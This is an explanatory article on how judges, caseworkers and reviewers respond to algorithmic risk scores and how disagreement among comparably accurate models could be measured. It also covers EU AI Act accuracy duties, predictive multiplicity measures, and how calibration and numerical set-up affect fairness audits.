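The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score arrested people's risk of missing court dates or committing new crimes. A local formula then turns the scores into a bail recommendation. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff provided the PSA only in even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the first 1,891 cases and reported little overall effect. The court released people without cash bail 74.4% of the time with the PSA and 74.8% without it.

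The average concealed changes in both directions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used a slightly updated version of the data and found that decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not. When the PSA recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the share of people given cash bail from 43% to 52%. When it recommended release without cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the share released that way from 85% to 89%. If these effects also held for people on whom two models gave opposite recommendations, the choice of model would change the bail decision for about 12 in 100 of them.

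The full trial confirmed that the PSA affected release decisions. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that when judges saw the PSA, release without cash bail fell from 58% to 45% among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime. A first analysis that finds little effect, like the one in admissions, can therefore miss a real effect.

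The changes in Dane County had no detectable benefit, so officials can evidently respond to a score even when it doesn't help them. Rearrests, missed court dates and days in jail stayed about the same, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions did not become more accurate. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and that bail changed the behavior of only about 5% of people.

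Utah ran a similar trial in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges required cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it. By its figures, the share of release recommendations that judges followed rose from about 20% to 28%. Even with the PSA, judges were much stricter than it recommended.

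### Cut-offs and recommendations

Virginia's courts use a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. People who score below a cut-off receive a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below and just above the cut-off, who should be nearly alike apart from the recommendation. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

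This result matters for the choice between models because a slightly different but equally accurate model would move some people across the cut-off, and Virginia's judges responded to which side a person was on. The judges' discretion reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. They followed fewer than half of the recommendations for alternatives, and seemed to use the scores less over time.

Judges also departed systematically from the recommendations, and were often lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual increase was four points. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending. In the version published in 2024, they concluded that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but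 lengthened sentences for young people.

A recommendation can affect decisions beyond the effect of the score behind it. Judges in Kentucky could already see a defendant's risk level when a 2011 policy began recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk, before and after the change. The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had probably ignored before, so she adjusted for this. The recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff.

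Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* supports the idea that outside pressure affects judges' decisions. It found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards.

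### When a reviewer can correct a score

A reviewer can sometimes catch a bad score by comparing it with other evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault caused a child-abuse hotline to display miscalculated risk scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that staff were more likely to refer a case for investigation when the displayed score was lower than the correct one, which suggests they noticed signs of danger elsewhere in the record. Disagreements between good models are harder to catch. If one model gives a borderline applicant a 5 and the other gives a 7, the file may fit both scores equally well, and the officer sees only one.

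Ignoring every score would remove the problem, but also any benefit. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, they arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills) reports a randomized trial of 4,681 cases in which giving child-protection workers access to an algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. The algorithm must have changed some of the workers' decisions to have this effect, and a different algorithm might have changed different ones.

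Human review is therefore most likely to keep a model's arbitrariness from affecting decisions when the score is a small part of what the reviewer knows. The admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and years of experience, and no cut-off or recommended decision to follow. Lee and colleagues think these conditions may explain their result, but they didn't vary them. Review offers much less protection when a cut-off triggers a recommendation, when reviewers can be blamed for departing from it, or when a score determines which files anyone reads.

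Human review does not guarantee consistent treatment either, although legal requirements for it are often based on the hope that people will correct a model's faults. Racial disparities grew in the Virginia courts that responded most to the risk score, partly because judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

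An organization with two good models could show reviewers both scores, so they can spend more time on files where the models conflict. None of these studies tested this. Reviewers would still have to decide what a conflict means, and some might pick the score that agrees with their first impression.

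## Accuracy under the EU AI Act

A reviewer who sees only one score can't tell whether an equally good model would have scored the applicant differently. The EU AI Act may eventually require companies to provide that information. It requires developers of some systems to report accuracy for "specific persons" or groups as well as overall. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that an overall figure can't satisfy this requirement. They propose measuring how much comparable models disagree about each person.

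### What the Act requires

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They also include AI used for education, employment and access to essential services, if it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system. The deployer, such as a bank or a university, uses it.

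Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. It sets no minimum, because the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Providers must declare their accuracy metrics and results in the instructions for use. The European Commission explained in its request for technical standards that accuracy here means the ability to perform the intended task, and that the share of correct predictions is only one measure of it. For a skin-cancer system, the number of missed cancers may matter more.

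The Act also requires some reporting of accuracy for particular people and groups. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the technical documentation for the authorities must include the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons" or groups of persons. Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to cover performance for specific persons or groups "when appropriate". Neither article requires anyone to give this information to the person the system assesses.

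### A later start and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

The amendments leave the wording of Articles 13 and 15 unchanged. Smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form. The Commission must specify where providers of regulated products can skip some requirements because other safety laws offer equivalent protection.

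Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model launched in November 2027 for years without any of this reporting.

Much will depend on harmonized standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the law, a provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

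### Does "specific persons" mean individuals?

Some steps in the argument that Frohnapfel and colleagues make rest on the text of the Act, while others are interpretation.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Accuracy means more than the overall share of correct predictions | The Act's definition of performance and the Commission's request for standards |
| Providers must report performance for specific persons or groups | The text of Annex IV and, "when appropriate", Article 13 |
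| Figures for groups are not enough, because the duty concerns individuals | Interpretation |
| Disagreement among comparable models measures performance for an individual | Interpretation |
| Deployers should measure the disagreement and involve a person when it is high | A recommendation that, as Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge, goes beyond the Act |

The third step is the most doubtful. When Frohnapfel and colleagues quote the two provisions, they leave out the reference to groups. Under the full wording, a provider could argue that it complies by reporting accuracy separately for women and men, or for different age groups. This reading also fits the usual meaning of accuracy, since a single prediction about one person is either right or wrong, and usually nobody knows which until later.

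The narrower reading also has a weakness. The provisions mention persons separately from groups, and the word "persons" would add little if group figures were always enough. But a provider rarely knows whom its customers will assess. Frohnapfel and colleagues raise this problem themselves and question whether testing on particular individuals during development makes sense. As one possible way to comply, they suggest that providers instead give deployers a tool that measures how much models disagree about each new person.

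No court has interpreted these duties, since they don't apply yet. The text clearly calls for more than one overall accuracy figure, but it's unclear whether it requires a figure for each applicant. If courts or standards bodies decide that it does, that reading would help an unlucky applicant from any group, whereas US claims over lending models depend on a disparity between groups.

### Measuring conflict about one person

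Suppose ten models of similar accuracy assess a job applicant, and seven recommend an interview while three recommend rejection. The applicant's conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority, here 3/10, or 0.3. In general, if n₁ models predict yes and n₀ predict no,

conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. It gives much the same information as self-consistency, which is 0.53 for this applicant, but is easier to explain. A deployer can calculate it for a new applicant without knowing the right answer.

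Frohnapfel and colleagues summarize conflict across n people with δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ:

δ-ambiguity = (1/n) Σ 1[conflict ratio of person i > δ]

The table adds four more applicants to the example.

| Applicant | Models for an interview | Models against | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
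| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When δ is 0, the measure is the same as ordinary ambiguity and counts applicants 1, 3 and 4, or 60%. It counts 40% when δ is 0.2, and only applicant 4, or 20%, when δ is 0.4. A higher δ therefore separates applicants 3 and 4, who are both counted under ordinary ambiguity.

Ten models are too few for a reliable ratio. If 10% of all comparable models would reverse a decision, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a ratio of 0 doesn't rule out a conflict.

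### Varying the data as well as the settings

Listing every comparable model is usually impossible, so Frohnapfel and colleagues trained many variants and kept those within the error tolerance. They tested which kinds of variation reveal the most conflict.

The researchers began with artificial data in three clusters. Each outer cluster contained only one class, while the middle one held half the points and mixed the two classes at random. Ideally, good models would therefore divide evenly over the points in the middle cluster and agree on the rest. They trained decision trees, varying the trees' depth, the rule for choosing questions and the random seed.

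When the researchers trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 points, the trees behaved similarly even in the middle cluster, probably because they had all learned the same accidental patterns. The researchers then trained 200 trees on different bootstrap samples of 800 points from the original 8,000. These trees came close to the true conflict ratios and fell short mainly at the highest levels of conflict. Changing the data therefore mattered more than training 50 times as many models.

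The results were similar on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. The researchers compared pools of up to 253 trees. Varying only the settings revealed the least conflict, and leaving out one of the 13 features at random also revealed relatively little. Resampling the training data, adding small errors to it and drawing new people for each tree all revealed more, and the results of these three methods largely matched for individuals.

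Resampling even found more people with a conflict ratio above 0.4 than drawing new people did. It may overestimate conflict, because the resampled trees were trained on 2,800 or 4,200 cases instead of 7,000, and smaller samples usually make models less stable. In further tests with boosted trees, neural networks and other datasets, conflict was nearly always higher with resampling than without it.

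### Five hundred trees against two million

For small decision trees, Frohnapfel and colleagues could check their pools against TreeFARMS, the method that lists every good tree. On the ProPublica rearrest data, TreeFARMS found more than two million trees, which together had an ambiguity of 52.0%. A pool of 500 retrained trees had an ambiguity of 48.0%. If all 500 are also on the full list, as intended, the pool identified about 92% of the people who receive conflicting predictions from trees on that list. Xin and colleagues had earlier shown that retraining finds only a tiny part of the full list, but that part can evidently contain most of the conflicts.

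The pools were less accurate than the full list about how much conflict each person faced. They overstated the share of people above higher levels of δ on the rearrest and student dropout data, and tended to understate it on data from the European Social Survey. One reason is that the full list gives every tree equal weight, including trees that ordinary training would almost never produce, while the pools give more weight to the kinds of trees a developer is likely to get. The pools therefore seem a better basis for telling an applicant what another developer might have decided. The comparison covers only small trees, and nobody has a complete list of good neural networks to check a pool against.

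### Who sets the tolerance and the pool

A conflict ratio depends on which models count as comparable. Frohnapfel and colleagues used a tolerance of ten percentage points for the trees in the census experiment. The best tree was 77.6% accurate, so a tree with 67.6% accuracy could still count as comparable, even though it would make 1,000 more mistakes per 10,000 people. Marx and colleagues had used a tolerance of one point in their main rearrest analysis. In tests on further datasets, Frohnapfel and colleagues set the tolerance wide enough for at least 200 of 2,000 models to qualify. That is convenient for an experiment, but a regulator would want the application to determine how good a model has to be.

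The best model's score can also be partly luck. In the artificial data, half of the outcomes were coin tosses, so no model could average more than about 75% on new cases. The best tree scored 78.2% on the 2,000 test points, roughly as expected from the luckiest of 10,000 trees. The tolerance was therefore about three points stricter than it appeared.

Decisions made before training also affect multiplicity. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) found that changing how missing values are filled in could change multiplicity from 14% to 24% in income data. They also showed that the effect of noisy data depends on whether the developer accepts models within a set tolerance of the best model or requires a fixed level of accuracy.

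Suppose that the best model errs on 20% of cases, and chance flips 10% of the outcomes. Its error rises to 26%, and gaps between models shrink to 80% of their former size. If the provider accepts every model within two points of the best, more models now qualify, because this includes all those originally within 2.5 points. But if the provider accepts only models with an error below 25%, none qualify. Both rules sound reasonable, so a provider could report less conflict by switching rules. A standard would have to specify the rule, the types of variation and the number of models in advance.

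Providers would also have to store the alternative models and run them for each applicant. This takes little storage and computation for 200 small trees but could take a lot for large language models.

### When all the models are wrong

Agreement among models doesn't prove that they are right, and a deployer who used the conflict ratio as a measure of correctness would have been misled on the rearrest data. There, the majority vote of the random forests that Cooper and colleagues trained was wrong about 23% of the time even when the ratio was below 0.14.

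*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) studies how an automated audit could choose cases for human review. Its consistency score combines how clearly a group of models favors an answer with how much each model's prediction varies under small changes to the model's internal representation of the case. The audit sends cases with low scores to an expert.

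Such an audit can mistakenly send a correct prediction for review, which wastes the expert's time, or let a wrong prediction through. In tests with language models, using several models instead of one substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that went unchecked, but moderately increased the number of reviews. A fairly small group of models could closely reproduce the choices of a much larger one, though small groups typically sent fewer correct predictions for review and let more wrong ones through.

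Banerjee and colleagues assume that the expert always gives the right answer, which is optimistic given how reviewers have responded to risk scores in courts. Providers would still need to test their systems against real outcomes, including those of people about whom all the models agree.

### Conflict ratios and uncertainty estimates

Frohnapfel and colleagues prefer conflict ratios to standard uncertainty estimates because developers can retrain any kind of model and the result is easy to interpret. The choice of tolerance and pool is an assumption, although they say the method requires no further assumptions.

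The simplest rival is the probability that many models already give with each prediction. The two measures give different warnings. Suppose an employer interviews applicants whose chance of doing well in the job is above 50%, and ten comparable models assess two people:

| Applicant | Predicted chances | Conflict ratio | Probability from any one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% from all ten models | 0 | Close to the cut-off |
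| B | 30% from five models, 70% from the other five | 0.5 | Well away from the cut-off |

The conflict ratio does not show that the decision about applicant A is nearly a coin toss. A single model's probability does not show the problem with applicant B, because each model's prediction seems fairly certain. Reporting the range of probabilities across the models would reveal both problems. Watson-Daniels and colleagues reported such ranges for rearrest, calling them viable prediction ranges.

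Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that uncertainty estimates and multiplicity can identify the same people, for instance when noise causes the uncertainty and the type of model suits the data. They expect multiplicity to be especially useful when the people a system assesses differ from those in its training data.

Trying to improve calibration can make models disagree more. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets and adjusted their probabilities with three common methods. The adjustments improved calibration and reduced disagreement when the models were badly calibrated, but could make both worse when the models were already well calibrated, particularly if a flexible method had little data to learn from. Cavus warns that someone could exploit this by choosing the adjustment that gives a particular applicant the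 desired result. The model's overall performance would barely change, so an auditor who checked only calibration and accuracy would not notice.

### Audits that change with the computer

Even with a fixed model, results can depend on how the computer rounds numbers, which some chips and programs do more coarsely to save time. If rounding changes a score by δ (here a change in score, not a level of conflict), it can reverse a decision only if the score was within δ of the cut-off.

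In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) changed only the numerical set-up and kept the models, records, cut-offs and audit code the same. They tested three kinds of tabular model and two language models on public data about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. The smaller language model made the same 204,204 decisions with strict 32-bit arithmetic as with more precise 64-bit arithmetic. A faster setting, which some software turns on by default, changed 41 decisions on one graphics chip and 39 on another. The reported overlap implies that only about 22 decisions changed on both chips.

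These changes affected about 0.02% of decisions, far fewer than retraining typically does, and changed none of the audit's planned pass-or-fail results. In a later analysis with survey weights, however, one gap between groups rose from 0.04999 to just over 0.0501, crossing the limit of 0.05.

Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had larger effects. On the employment task, an 8-bit version of the larger language model selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the original. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 percentage points to 4.2, so the compressed version passed a fairness audit with a five-point limit that the original had failed. But it passed because it selected more people. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number as the original, it failed the test on selection rates.

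A different set-up changed a pass-or-fail result at the original cut-offs only when the result was borderline, meaning that its margin of error already included the limit. For the smaller language model, the logistic regressions and the neural networks, compressed or lower-precision set-ups changed 6 of 17 borderline results and none of the other 43. An auditor could therefore prevent much of the confusion by reporting borderline results as uncertain.

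Zhang and Chu propose that auditors declare the set-ups, groups, weights and tests before scoring anyone, then report how each result varies between set-ups separately from its margin of error. Providers could follow the same procedure for the accuracy figures they declare under Article 15, testing the compressed version of the model if deployers will use it.
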